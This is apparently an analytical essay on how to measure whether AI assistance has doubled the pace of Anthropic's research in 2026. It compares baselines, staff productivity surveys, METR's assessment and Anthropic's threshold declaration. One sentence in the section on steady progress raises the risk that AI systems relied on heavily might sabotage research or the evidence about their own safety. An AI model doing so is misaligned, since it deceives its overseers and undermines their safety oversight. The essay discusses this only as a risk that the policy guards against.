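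The result also depends on the date assigned to each model. Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview widely on February 24, six weeks before the announcement. Using that date would put the model about 7.4 points above the line, or six and a half months ahead. A developer can use either date, as long as it treats older models the same way. If it starts holding models back for longer before release, progress measured by release date will appear slower than progress inside the company.

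### Do other measures agree?

To look for an acceleration, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight types of trend, including a straight line, two separate lines and several upward curves, to four measures of capability. It fitted each trend without the later AI models, then tested how well the trend predicted their results up to six months ahead. This is a tougher test than comparing slopes, because a flexible curve can fit past results very closely without predicting later ones.

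| Measure | Faster than a steady trend since 2023? |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's public capability index | Yes |
| METR's time horizon | Yes |
| An index of mathematics benchmarks | Yes |
| An index based on WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks | No |

For the three measures that sped up, the best predictions came from fitting one straight line to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and another to the other models. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. But several upward-bending curves predicted the later models nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine the rate of growth. The difference matters for a threshold because two lines would mean that progress sped up once and has since been steady at the faster pace, while a curve would mean that it is still accelerating.

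The WeirdML result may be an exception because models get only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change. The other three measures mostly cover coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. The speedup may be smaller for work such as choosing a good research question, which is far harder for companies to train models on.

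A single score can also miss a speedup in the abilities that matter most for AI research. Mythos 5.1's overall index score was on the recent trend. METR tested the model before its release on a constrained contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and Anthropic published the findings in September. Mythos 5.1 did markedly better than Fable 5 and Opus 5. METR considered this consistent with an above-trend gain in some skills relevant to AI research, though it thought Anthropic might have trained its models on similar tasks. Mythos 5.1 performed below expert level on open-ended research and conceptual argument.

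### Which measures stay comparable over the years

The most direct way to keep a measure comparable is to give old and new models the same task under the same conditions. In June 2026, Anthropic discovered that it had not been running one of its automated tests under quite the same conditions each time. In this test, a model gets code that trains a small language model and has to make it run faster, and its score is the speedup it achieves. That score depends partly on the computer's processor, and Anthropic had been using whichever processor was available. It then chose one type and retested ten models.

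Opus 4.5's score hardly changed, at 16.5 times, but Opus 4.7's rose from 34.8 to 50.7 times. The speedup therefore grew 3.1-fold between the two models under the new scores, compared with 2.1-fold under the old ones.

Even a well-controlled task eventually becomes less informative. On this test, Mythos 5 and Opus 5 achieved almost the same speedup, 69.6 and 68.5 times. Anthropic later introduced a harder version that starts from code someone has already optimised, on which Opus 5 achieved a speedup of 14.2 times and Mythos 5 only 8.4. Many older models might make no progress on the harder version at all, which would break the series.

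METR's time horizon has the advantage of a fixed unit, the time a skilled person needs for a task. METR's result indicated that the doubling time had fallen from seven months to four, a speedup of 1.75 times. Ho and colleagues compared this with their 2024 result, which was close at 1.95. The time horizon's main weakness is still the shortage of tasks long enough to tell the strongest models apart.

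Counts of a company's AI use are much less comparable over time, because a newer agent may achieve far more in a day than an older one. The OpenAI figure that Fortune quoted, 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, could stay the same while AI's contribution doubled. The figure could also triple because agents had become cheaper, without research getting any faster.

OpenAI's perplexity proposal from autumn 2026 avoids some of these problems because it has no maximum score in the ordinary sense. But assessors have to choose the text carefully, since text that is too old or too recent would lead them to overestimate progress. If the text is so old that newer models saw it in training, those models will appear better than they are. Recent text mentions people, products and events that older models have never encountered, which makes the older models look worse.

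Comparisons between companies must also account for differences in how their models split text into tokens, the pieces they predict one at a time. Shorter tokens are individually easier to predict, but a passage contains more of them, so assessors should compare the total prediction error on the same passage, not the average per token.

Choosing the scale is harder. Some of what people write is unpredictable, so perplexity can't fall forever, and nobody knows its lower limit. In OpenAI's figures, the logarithm of perplexity falls from 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and then to 0.76 for a much newer model. The second fall is 1.9 times as large as the first. But if the logarithm's lower limit were 0.6, GPT-4 would have closed about a fifth of GPT-3.5's gap to that limit, and the newer model about half of GPT-4's. Measured by the logarithm of the remaining gap, the second step would be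 2.9 times as large as the first.

If the two steps had taken equally long, the speedup calculated from the same three numbers would therefore be just under a twofold threshold or well over it, depending on the scale. A developer that used perplexity would have to choose the scale, the text and the baseline models before it knew the next result.

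## Estimating the pace without AI help

To work out how much of a measured speedup comes from AI, an assessor has to compare the current pace with the no-AI baseline, which is the estimated pace of the same people with the same chips but no AI help.

Suppose a company's capability index used to rise by 12 points a year and now rises by 24. If extra staff and chips would have raised the pace to 18 points without AI help, AI help has sped up progress by a factor of only 1.33 (24 ÷ 18), although the pace has doubled. If ideas have become harder to find and the pace would have dropped to 8 points without AI help, the factor is 3 (24 ÷ 8).

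Anthropic wants its threshold to catch the early stages of a feedback loop, so it looks at how much a model contributes to the pace of progress, not how fast a company using the model is moving. This distinction first decided a verdict in April 2026, because the slope ratio for Mythos Preview suggested that the pace might have doubled and Anthropic had to judge how much of the speedup came from AI.

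### Who or what caused the jump?

Anthropic gave four reasons for concluding that AI had not doubled its pace. The most direct was that Anthropic had traced the gains it could identify to advances by its human researchers. It interviewed the people involved to confirm that they had done the work without significant help from the AI models of the time.

Readers of the system card can't check this finding. Anthropic acknowledges that this is the evidence it can least support publicly, because the details of the research are sensitive. The company did give external reviewers more information.

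Interviews are also better for establishing who had an idea than how long the work would have taken without AI. Suppose a researcher thinks of a new training method unaided, and AI agents then write the code for the experiments, cutting the project from six weeks to four. The researcher could honestly describe the advance as human, although AI brought it forward by two weeks. Anthropic may have asked about this kind of help, but it did not publish its questions.

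A rival explanation, which also doesn't involve AI help, is that Anthropic may simply have spent more compute on a bigger model. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the jump, suggests this and cites leaked information that Mythos Preview belongs to a new tier above Opus, but its author could not find reliable compute estimates to test the idea. If it is right, the jump might be temporary, which would fit the fact that later models did not pull further ahead of the old trend line. It would also mean that Anthropic was right to rule out AI help but overlooked part of the cause.

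Another of Anthropic's reasons was timing. The trend up to Mythos Preview reflects the help its developers got from earlier models. Mythos Preview could speed up only the development of later models, which nobody had yet seen in April.

This is correct, and it limits what any capability trend can show. If Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 had doubled the pace of research, the speedup would have shown up in Mythos Preview's score, and Anthropic would already have crossed its threshold with an older model. The timing argument therefore helps to show that Mythos Preview did not cause a speedup, but not that Anthropic was still below its threshold. Nor does it show that Mythos Preview's own contribution would be small. By September, Anthropic could look at models built with Mythos Preview's help and saw no further acceleration, but it warned that its indicators lag and that it would have difficulty measuring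 a very recent speedup. If research were moving at twice the normal pace, a four-month lag would hide what would normally be eight months of progress.

Anthropic also reported that, in the first weeks of internal use, staff credited Mythos Preview with several major research contributions. When Anthropic followed up on each claim, it found that the contribution was real but smaller than it had seemed, or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

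Anthropic was right to follow up, but it checked only the positive claims, which it acknowledges introduces some selection bias. This check can correct exaggerated successes, but it won't find contributions that nobody thought to report. If AI saves every researcher an hour a day on routine work, the company will move faster even though nobody announces a breakthrough. A gradual speedup would probably consist largely of savings like these.

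An outside test published in the same system card had more mixed results. The testers gave Mythos Preview an unpublished machine-learning problem, and it rediscovered four of the five key insights, compared with two for Opus 4.6. They estimated that an experienced research engineer would need several days to a week to find and implement the same four. The model missed the fifth insight partly because it ran short of time and partly because it judged its own ideas poorly and tested them too little. The problem also gave quick, clear feedback, which many research problems do not.

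### From fourfold productivity to faster progress

Anthropic's remaining reason was that higher staff productivity does not speed up progress by the same factor. It surveyed technical staff on how much more productive they were with Mythos Preview than they would be with no AI, and the geometric mean, which gives less weight to a few very high answers, was about fourfold. Anthropic estimated that this had less than doubled its overall pace of progress, and that doubling the pace through productivity alone would take an uplift roughly ten times as large.

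The company based this on its estimates of the elasticity of progress, meaning how strongly progress responds to researchers' output. It did not publish the estimates, but its statement allows a rough inference. Suppose the elasticity, e, is constant:

progress multiplier = uplift^e

If a 40-fold uplift would exactly double progress, e is about 0.19 (log 2 ÷ log 40). A fourfold uplift then makes progress about 1.3 times as fast, because 4^0.19 ≈ 1.3. Anthropic has not published this figure, and "roughly an order of magnitude" is loose. If doubling progress required a 20-fold uplift, a fourfold uplift would make progress about 1.4 times as fast; if it required an 80-fold uplift, about 1.2 times.

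An elasticity below 1 is plausible. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presents a theoretical model of AI research in which researchers working in parallel partly duplicate each other's efforts, so doubling the effort less than doubles progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists other bottlenecks, including tasks that AI can't yet help with and the compute needed for experiments.

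But a bottleneck may not produce a constant elasticity. Suppose half the time it takes to make an advance goes on staff work and half on waiting for experiments, and AI speeds up only the staff work. A fourfold uplift cuts the total time to 62.5% (50% + 12.5%), so progress is 1.6 times as fast. A 40-fold uplift makes it 1.95 times as fast, and no uplift can more than double the pace. This model fits Anthropic's statement about as well as a constant elasticity does, but it implies that AI had already sped up progress by 60% rather than 30%.

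Published research does not settle which picture is closer to the truth. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how easily AI companies can substitute researchers' work for compute. In their main model, the two were strong substitutes, so a company with much more research labour could progress faster without more chips. In an alternative model, which assumed that experiments need more compute as frontier models grow, extra labour achieved little without more compute. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed, because it is unclear whether experiments have to grow in that way.

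Forecasters have used a much higher exponent than 0.19. The AI Futures Model uses 0.5, according to *Suppose uplift at the start of 2026 was 1.6x*, a forum discussion of the model. It takes the square root of the "parallel" uplift (like adding more researchers) to get the "serial" uplift (like making the existing researchers work faster).

| Productivity uplift | Multiplier if e = 0.19 | Multiplier if e = 0.5 |
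|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| 40 | 2.0 | 6.3 |

With an exponent of 0.5, the uplift that Anthropic's staff reported would double the speed of research labour. The pace of overall progress might still not double, because some progress comes from buying more compute and data. *My picture of the present in AI*, another forum post, puts the rest at perhaps 60% or 80% of the total. If AI doubled the speed of only that part, overall progress would be 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast. Doubling the overall pace would take about a five- to sevenfold uplift.

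Anthropic's conclusion still holds under these assumptions, but by a much smaller margin. Less than a doubling of the productivity staff reported would change it, rather than a tenfold increase. The conclusion therefore depends more on the exponent than on the survey, and outsiders can't see how Anthropic estimated the exponent.

A low exponent would not rule out a runaway loop either, because it only describes how much faster progress becomes after a given uplift. Each advance leads to a bigger one if research labour grows quickly enough to outweigh the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. Researchers express this as a ratio, r, and acceleration continues while r is above 1. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* cites central estimates by Ho and Whitfill of between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI, although a shortage of compute could still stop the loop.

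### What "four times as productive" means

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers what would follow if the survey result were taken at face value. On one straightforward reading, Anthropic should be indifferent between keeping its AI and trading it for technical staff who each do four hours' work in every hour. If that were true, the author would expect powerful AI much sooner.

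Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a March 2026 poll of 130 people across the company's research teams. The median respondent reported about four times as much output as without AI. Polling more people doesn't make the estimate more reliable if people tend to guess too high. In findings that Anthropic published in September, METR suspected that the reported uplift for Mythos Preview was too high, though METR had not examined the company's survey method.

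Code output provides a partial check. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In July, METR (2026) used a standard economic formula to calculate that, if coding took up half of a researcher's time before AI, this increase would multiply the researcher's total output by 8^0.5, or about 2.8. METR assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the real gain. On the other hand, METR left out any AI help with other tasks.

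The same researcher could honestly report very different uplifts, depending on which week's work they have in mind. Suppose that in 2024 they spent 20 hours a week on coding and 20 on everything else. They still divide their time this way, but AI now lets them write eight times as much code per hour.

| Work compared | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| A typical week in 2024 | 40 | 22.5 | 1.8× |
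| A typical week in 2026 | 180 | 40 | 4.5× |

A person asked how much AI helps will probably think of this week's work and report 4.5. But nobody would have spent 160 hours writing all that code by hand, because much of it was worth writing only once AI made it quick to write. The survey has its own baseline problem, because the researcher now spends a larger share of their work on tasks AI does well.

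METR (2026) tried to avoid this in a May survey by asking separately about speed and value. Speed is how much less time a task takes, and value is how much more work the person gets done that they or their team would find worthwhile. METR considers value closer to a true multiplier on an employee's work. A separate METR (2026) note explains that weighting tasks by how people spent their time before AI should, by itself, give a lower bound on the uplift. In the example, the 2024 week gives that lower figure.

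If the true uplift from Mythos Preview was closer to 2 than to 4, Anthropic's April verdict is more likely to be correct. With an exponent of 0.5, an uplift of 2 would make progress only 1.4 times as fast.

### The July 2026 test

Anthropic added the no-AI baseline to the threshold when it revised its policy in July. It now considers dramatic acceleration to have occurred if two conditions hold.

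- It observes or expects AI's overall capabilities to improve at double the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to research, and also at double the fastest rate it has seen without them over at least three model generations.
- It is plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to factors such as more staff or compute, so that if the trend continues, progress seems likely to accelerate even more.

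The second condition is met if Anthropic finds it plausible that AI caused a doubling, even if it can't prove this. If it can't tell whether the doubling came from AI or from its researchers, the uncertainty counts in favour of stronger safeguards.

The first condition is harder to meet because the current pace has to be double the higher of the two rates. Suppose the fastest pace Anthropic ever achieved without much AI help was 10 points a year.

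| What has changed | Pace now without AI | Actual pace | AI's multiplier | Pace needed | Doubled? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only AI help | 10 | 20 | 2.0 | 20 | Yes |
| AI help, plus more staff and chips | 15 | 24 | 1.6 | 30 | No |
| AI help, but ideas are harder to find | 4 | 10 | 2.5 | 20 | No |
| More AI help, and ideas are harder to find | 5 | 20 | 4.0 | 20 | Yes |

The expected rate without AI prevents a false alarm when a company simply grows, as in the second row. The historical rate prevents an alarm in the third row, where progress is more than twice as fast as it would be without AI but no faster than before. Anthropic chose this deliberately, reasoning that whatever is slowing the research might keep cancelling out AI's growing help.

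### Steady progress with growing AI help

There are good reasons for Anthropic's choice. Safeguards have to keep up with the actual pace of progress, and a steady pace gives safety teams as much time as they had before. A company can also measure the historical rate, whereas it has to guess the rate without AI. If that guess alone could trigger costly safeguards, people would keep arguing about how to make it.

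The weakness is that AI's growing multiplier and the falling pace without AI need not stay in balance. Suppose the multiplier grows by 30% with each generation of models, and the pace without AI falls just enough to offset that growth. If ideas stop getting harder to find after four generations but AI keeps improving, the two will no longer cancel out.

| Generation | Pace without AI | AI's multiplier | Actual pace |
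|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1.0 | 10 |
| 1 | 7.7 | 1.3 | 10 |
| 2 | 5.9 | 1.7 | 10 |
| 3 | 4.6 | 2.2 | 10 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 10 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 13 |
| 6 | 3.5 | 4.8 | 17 |
| 7 | 3.5 | 6.3 | 22 |

A developer that compared the actual pace only with the pace without AI would reach a twofold threshold at generation 3. Under Anthropic's July wording, it would reach the threshold only at generation 7, when the observed pace doubles. For four generations, the capability chart shows nothing unusual while AI takes over most of the work of sustaining progress. Anthropic could act sooner if it expected the doubling, but a flat trend gives it little reason to.

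The July rule also requires a much larger contribution from AI if research is getting harder. If the pace without AI has halved, AI has to quadruple it before the company reaches double its historical rate. That would take a 1,600-fold productivity uplift (40 × 40) with the exponent of 0.19 inferred from Anthropic's April statement, or a 16-fold uplift with an exponent of 0.5.

Heavy dependence on AI is a danger even when progress is steady, because AI systems might sabotage the research or the evidence about their own safety. But Anthropic has a separate threshold for this risk, which covers AI systems that it relies on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. It has already judged that this threshold applies to its models. Anthropic would also cross the research threshold if AI could replace all its researchers, however steady the pace. The gap in the July wording therefore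 mainly affects how much warning Anthropic gets before steady progress becomes rapid.

Steady progress with growing AI help is close to how Anthropic describes its own situation. In September, Anthropic called internal use of recent models "a key factor in maintaining the current rate of progress". According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic said in its August Risk Report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but probably not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. By that estimate, Anthropic's speedup would not have crossed the threshold in August under a simple comparison with the no-AI pace either.

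In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi struggles to reconcile the apparent speed of AI progress with a chart that shows little acceleration. thezvi considers whether progress has become harder, offsetting AI's contribution, but thinks this explanation "feels like a stretch".

### When did AI help begin?

The July test requires a rate from a time without "significant AI contributions", but Anthropic does not specify when that time ended. Its code records suggest that it ended around the end of 2024. Anthropic reports that the amount of code each engineer merged was constant from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude could run code itself instead of just suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026 as models worked for longer without supervision.

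A cutoff at the end of 2024 would be reasonable on this evidence, but it would leave only about ten months of Anthropic's historical trend line, which starts in March 2024. The test calls for at least three generations of models, so Anthropic would have to extend the line back to older models.

The full line runs until February 2026, so it includes more than a year in which AI was helping. The median respondent in Anthropic's survey thought that Opus 4.6, the last model on the line, doubled their productivity. Under the two exponents above, that would make progress 1.1 to 1.4 times as fast. If AI had sped up progress that much over the whole line, doubling the line's slope would mean progressing 2.3 to 2.8 times as fast as without AI. The distortion is probably smaller, because AI helped much less with the earlier models. But moving the cutoff later adds more AI-assisted progress to a baseline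 that is supposed to contain almost none.

The other half of the test relies on people's judgment of how fast Anthropic would progress today without AI. Recent hires can only imagine doing the job without AI agents, while colleagues who did it in 2023 remember smaller models, fewer chips and a much smaller company. Remembering how fast they wrote code then doesn't tell them how fast a company of today's size would progress without AI.

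The estimate also depends on what "without AI" means. If Anthropic switched off its models tomorrow, research would slow dramatically, because its teams have built their tools and habits around them. If it had never had the models, it would have hired more engineers and organised the work differently, and research would probably be faster than after a sudden switch-off. Survey respondents asked about working without AI could imagine either situation, and imagining the switch-off makes AI's contribution look larger.

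A developer could test the first case by having randomly chosen teams work without AI for a few weeks. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials to improve their estimates of how labour and compute combine in AI research. But a short trial would mainly show how people cope with losing tools they depend on.

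## Reaching a verdict on the 2026 evidence

In August 2026, Anthropic judged that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research, and in November it declared that its threshold had been met. New evidence arrived in between, but Anthropic had already been much closer to the threshold in August than its public wording suggested.

### A near miss in August

The August Risk Report covers the models Anthropic had on July 15. According to Benzinga, the company reported that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code merged into its production systems. It also reported that AI had made research significantly faster, though not twice as fast as it would be without AI. Anthropic was less confident of this than before, partly because its most concrete tests were becoming too easy to measure further improvement.

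Anthropic gave METR a private version of the same report, which Brinsa (2026) compares with the public version in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97.

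At 1.97 times the normal pace, a company makes 23.6 months of progress in a year, compared with 24 months at twice the normal pace. The difference is about 11 days of progress, and no measurement in this field is nearly that precise.

Anthropic's public wording is still defensible. If the best estimate is slightly below two and the true figure is probably lower still, "not yet" is the right answer to a yes-or-no question. But readers of the public version could not tell whether the estimate was just below two or well below it. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", and it would not have revealed anything confidential.

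When the estimate is this close to the threshold, its date matters as much as its value. If AI's contribution was growing by 30% a year, it would have gone from 1.97 to 2 in about three weeks. Anthropic published on August 14, a month after the coverage date, so its verdict could have been out of date before anyone outside the company read it.

In November, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had crossed the threshold. These judgments are compatible because Anthropic treats a doubling as a possible early warning, not as the danger itself. Its main concern is a feedback loop that produces an "effective scaleup" of between a thousandfold and ten billionfold within a year, according to a passage from the August report that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes.

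The bottom of that range is uncomfortably close to the warning, which is set at a doubling. If "effective scaleup" means growth in effective compute, and normal growth is 35-fold a year, as Anthropic estimated in 2024, a thousandfold increase equals 1.9 years of progress in one, and a ten-billionfold increase equals about 6.5. The warning would then go off just after the mildest version of the danger had arrived. It would go off before the danger if Anthropic now assumes sufficiently slower normal growth. At 12-fold a year, which leaves out the informal factor for post-training, the range would run from 2.8 to 9.3 years of progress in one.

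### Against the pace of 2024 and 2025

According to Bot Mutiny, METR then did its own investigation, with evaluators working inside Anthropic for eleven weeks, ending on October 29. Their combined hours equaled those of roughly two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the baseline period, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. If that range is treated as ordinary statistical error, there is roughly a 40% chance that the true ratio is above 2. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave METR ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Its overall judgment was "around twice", and it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3.

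A doubling against this baseline is about as likely as not. A baseline from before the general speedup of spring 2024 would probably give a higher ratio.

The ratio of 1.4 for models from all developers is harder to interpret. METR offered two explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated. Part of its speedup may then not be real, which would weaken the case that Anthropic had crossed its threshold. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do, which would leave the case mostly intact.

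A baseline can also shift when someone summarises a finding. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as it had been a year earlier. METR's baseline period ended in October 2025, so "a year earlier" falls just after the faster period began. If the faster pace had held since then, Anthropic's pace in November 2026 would have been the same as in November 2025, not twice as fast. AP probably meant only to simplify, but a threshold written in those words would not have been met, despite the acceleration.

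### Against the pace without AI

METR tentatively guesses that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, which allows a rough estimate of the speedup over the no-AI baseline. If the pace from March 2024 to October 2025 is 1, the pace is now 1.9, and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, or 0.72. Without AI the pace would be 1.18, so AI multiplies it by about 1.6.

That is well below the 1.97 that METR derived from Anthropic's private figures, even though it describes a later period. One reason is that the calculation assumes AI did not speed up research during the baseline period. The multiplier would reach 2 only if AI had sped up research by about 30% on average between March 2024 and October 2025. That seems high, because for much of that time models mainly suggested code for people to run. The two estimates also measure different things, since METR's ratio comes from benchmark scores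 and Anthropic was estimating the speed of its research.

The calculation matters for a dispute over whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold before it admitted this. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's assessment that it had. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. Cotra summarises the first part of Anthropic's rule as a doubling of the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. On that reading the case is strong, because METR's baseline period includes some AI help, so the ratio to an AI-free past should be higher than 1.9.

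But Anthropic's rule also requires double the pace it would expect today without AI. On the figures above, that means a pace of 2.36, but METR measured only 1.9. The uncertainty could reverse this result. If the true ratio to the baseline period is 3, the top of METR's range, AI's multiplier is 2.1 and both parts of the condition are met.

Cotra may still be right, because Anthropic's rule covers a doubling that the company "expects" as well as one it observes. A company whose AI multiplier is 1.6 and rising could reasonably expect to reach 2 soon. Whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold by early November therefore depended more on how far ahead it was supposed to look than on the measurements.

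### Against human researchers

The August report uses a more precise test of whether a model could replace researchers than the staff surveys did. According to thezvi, Anthropic thinks a model that scores 85% on CoBench, its test of diagnosing past problems at the company, could fully substitute for its research staff.

| Model | CoBench score | Distance from 85% |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 50.3% | 34.7 points |
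| Mythos Preview | 54.8% | 30.2 points |
| Model 2 (unreleased) | 62.8% | 22.2 points |

Model 2 closed about a quarter of the gap that Mythos Preview had left. Three more gains of the same size would take a model to 87%. Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview widely in late February and had Model 2 by mid-July. At that rate, a model would pass the bar by about September 2027. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027.

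Anthropic removed the problems that Mythos Preview could already solve reliably, which lowers Mythos Preview's score more than any other model's. Model 2's lead over Mythos Preview may therefore be somewhat exaggerated. This selection also makes it more surprising that Mythos 5, the newer model, scored lower than Mythos Preview.

It is also unclear whether 85% would be enough. Anthropic's engineers had solved every problem in the test, and someone had already judged each one worth solving. A model could diagnose nearly all of them and still be poor at choosing what to work on, which the staff surveys suggested was one of the last things AI would take over.

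thezvi agrees that Claude could not yet replace the whole research staff, calls that a high bar, and thinks the more useful question is how far along Anthropic is. Substantial numbers of engineers were now reporting that models might fully replace junior employees within several months, and thezvi thought the failures they described were no worse than one would expect from a junior employee.

Anthropic published more relevant evidence in September. In a post on measuring the pace of AI development, it estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, though people still supervised the work. Nothing in the releases of that period looks like a 26-fold change, so this is the clearest case of a fixed-scale measure showing a change that a comparison of successive models would miss.

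There is also some reason to doubt the 26% figure. Anthropic relied on ratings from its own models, so AI helped judge how much of the research AI was leading. The figure is also a share of the work the company did in August 2026, much of which it would never have attempted in 2024. If Claude starts hundreds of experiments that nobody would have run by hand, its share of the total rises even if people still do as large a share of the work the company was doing in 2024.

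Even at face value, the 26% figure does not imply a doubling. If Claude's share of the work used to take 26% of staff time and now takes none, the staff can do 1.35 times as much work (1 ÷ 0.74). AI's help with the other 74% could easily raise that to twice as much, but the published share doesn't measure that help.

OpenAI's September figure for its agents isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's, because the two companies measured different things. OpenAI counted effort, including an agent's day spent on an experiment that a person had designed, whereas Anthropic counted only work that Claude led. OpenAI reported 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, which means agents put in about 76% of all the working days in its research organisation (3.1 ÷ 4.1), but this does not make its research three times as automated as Anthropic's. Neither company has published a figure using the other's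 measure.

### Against the last model

The August report also describes two unreleased models. Model 1 is broadly similar to Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. Model 2 is stronger, and Anthropic judged it a smaller step than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

Model 2 was 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on the capability index, which thezvi puts at only about a month of progress. An assessor with only that number would see a routine update. On CoBench, Model 2 was 12.5 points ahead, enough to close more than a third of the gap to full substitution. thezvi guesses that Anthropic built the model for internal research and did not bother to give it the general skills that the index rewards. If so, the index understates the kind of improvement that an acceleration threshold is meant to detect.

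The gain justified a reassessment, and Anthropic included Model 2 in the report. But the comparison can't show whether the company is working at 1.2 or 1.97 times its pace without AI.

### Four baselines, one set of evidence

| Baseline | Evidence from July to November 2026 | Danger level crossed? | How sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past period (March 2024 to October 2025) | 1.9 times as fast; other analyses give 1.1 to 2.9 | Doubling: about as likely as not. Fivefold: no | Unsure about a doubling; confident about fivefold |
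| No-AI pace | Just under 2 in Anthropic's private estimate; about 1.6 from METR's figures | Probably not by July, but close | Unsure; both figures depend on judgment |
| Human researchers | Model 2 scored 62.8% against a bar of 85%; Claude led 26% of the work | Full replacement: no. OpenAI's High level: yes, for GPT-6.2 Astra | Fairly confident about full replacement |
| Last assessed model | Model 2 was 1.5 points ahead on the index and 12.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on CoBench | The comparison can't answer this | Confident only that the step was smaller than the one to Mythos Preview |

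All the entries except the last two, for human researchers and the fivefold level, concern Anthropic measured by its own multiple. OpenAI's fivefold multiple refers to the time between generations of models, so applying it to METR's ratio is only a rough check, but the ratio is well below fivefold. On the same evidence, a company with Anthropic's rule would be arguing about whether it had crossed the threshold, while a company with OpenAI's rule could carry on.

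The effect of the baseline is easiest to see when the quantity measured stays the same. On the same capability-score data, Anthropic's pace in autumn 2026 was about 1.9 times its pace from March 2024 to October 2025, about 1.6 times the estimated pace without AI, and possibly no faster than a year earlier. Only the first ratio is high enough for anyone to consider declaring a doubling.

Other disagreements would remain even if everyone used the same baseline, and the largest comes from figures on code output. *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (Infobae, 2026) reports, citing a securities filing, that Anthropic's engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. Anthropic had reported eight times as much for the second quarter. Output therefore rose more than fivefold even against the previous quarter, although the two figures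 may count contributions differently.

The capability index shows nothing comparable. Scores rose over the summer at about the old rate, and METR's ratio for the whole year since October 2025 is 1.9. Both the 45 and the 1.9 compare 2026 with an earlier period that includes most of 2024, so the baseline explains very little of why they differ, and the rest comes from the difference between writing more code and building a better model.

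METR's July formula gives some idea of how much the difference shrinks between code and progress. If coding took up half of a researcher's time before AI, 45 times as much code means about 6.7 times as much total output (the square root of 45). Depending on which of the two earlier exponents is used to convert output into progress, progress is then 1.4 or 2.6 times as fast. The lower figure is well below Anthropic's threshold and the higher one is well above it. The choice of exponent matters more than the choice between any two of the fixed baselines in the table.

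The quantity also affects which fields appear to be speeding up. For the August report, Anthropic checked several areas of technology besides AI. According to thezvi, one interviewee estimated that AI had sped up robotics research by 10%, and people in biotechnology reported little effect so far because physical experiments still take as long as before. Those estimates also compare research with and without AI, but they are far below two.

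### From "may imminently meet" to "met"

Anthropic's formal position changed quickly after METR published. In an amended prospectus at the start of November, the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, as Zinner recounts. In a second amendment on November 10, it announced that it had met the threshold.

This was the first time the company had declared acceleration under the part of its rule that covers expected progress, and the decision looks right. The central estimate was just below two in July, the ratio was 1.9 in October, and there was no sign of a slowdown, so it took very little optimism about AI to forecast a ratio above two. Waiting until the measurements were confidently above two would have taken many more months.

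Anthropic could have reasoned the same way in August, when it already had the estimate just below two, was using Model 2 daily, and could see Claude's share of the research rising. Brinsa writes that in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged AI companies to slow down because AI was doing more and more of the work of creating its successors. For two months, the company's public warnings were stronger than its official verdict. A less favourable reading is that Anthropic acted only after an outside evaluator had quantified the acceleration. The published record doesn't show which reading is correct.

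Outsiders also can't check the number. METR reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, with the stated aim of keeping competitors from using confidential details to speed up their own work. That is a serious reason, because publishing the best ways to speed up research would help bring about the acceleration the threshold is meant to guard against. METR could still disclose that redactions had occurred, describe the kinds of evidence it had to leave out, and state its conclusions about risk freely.

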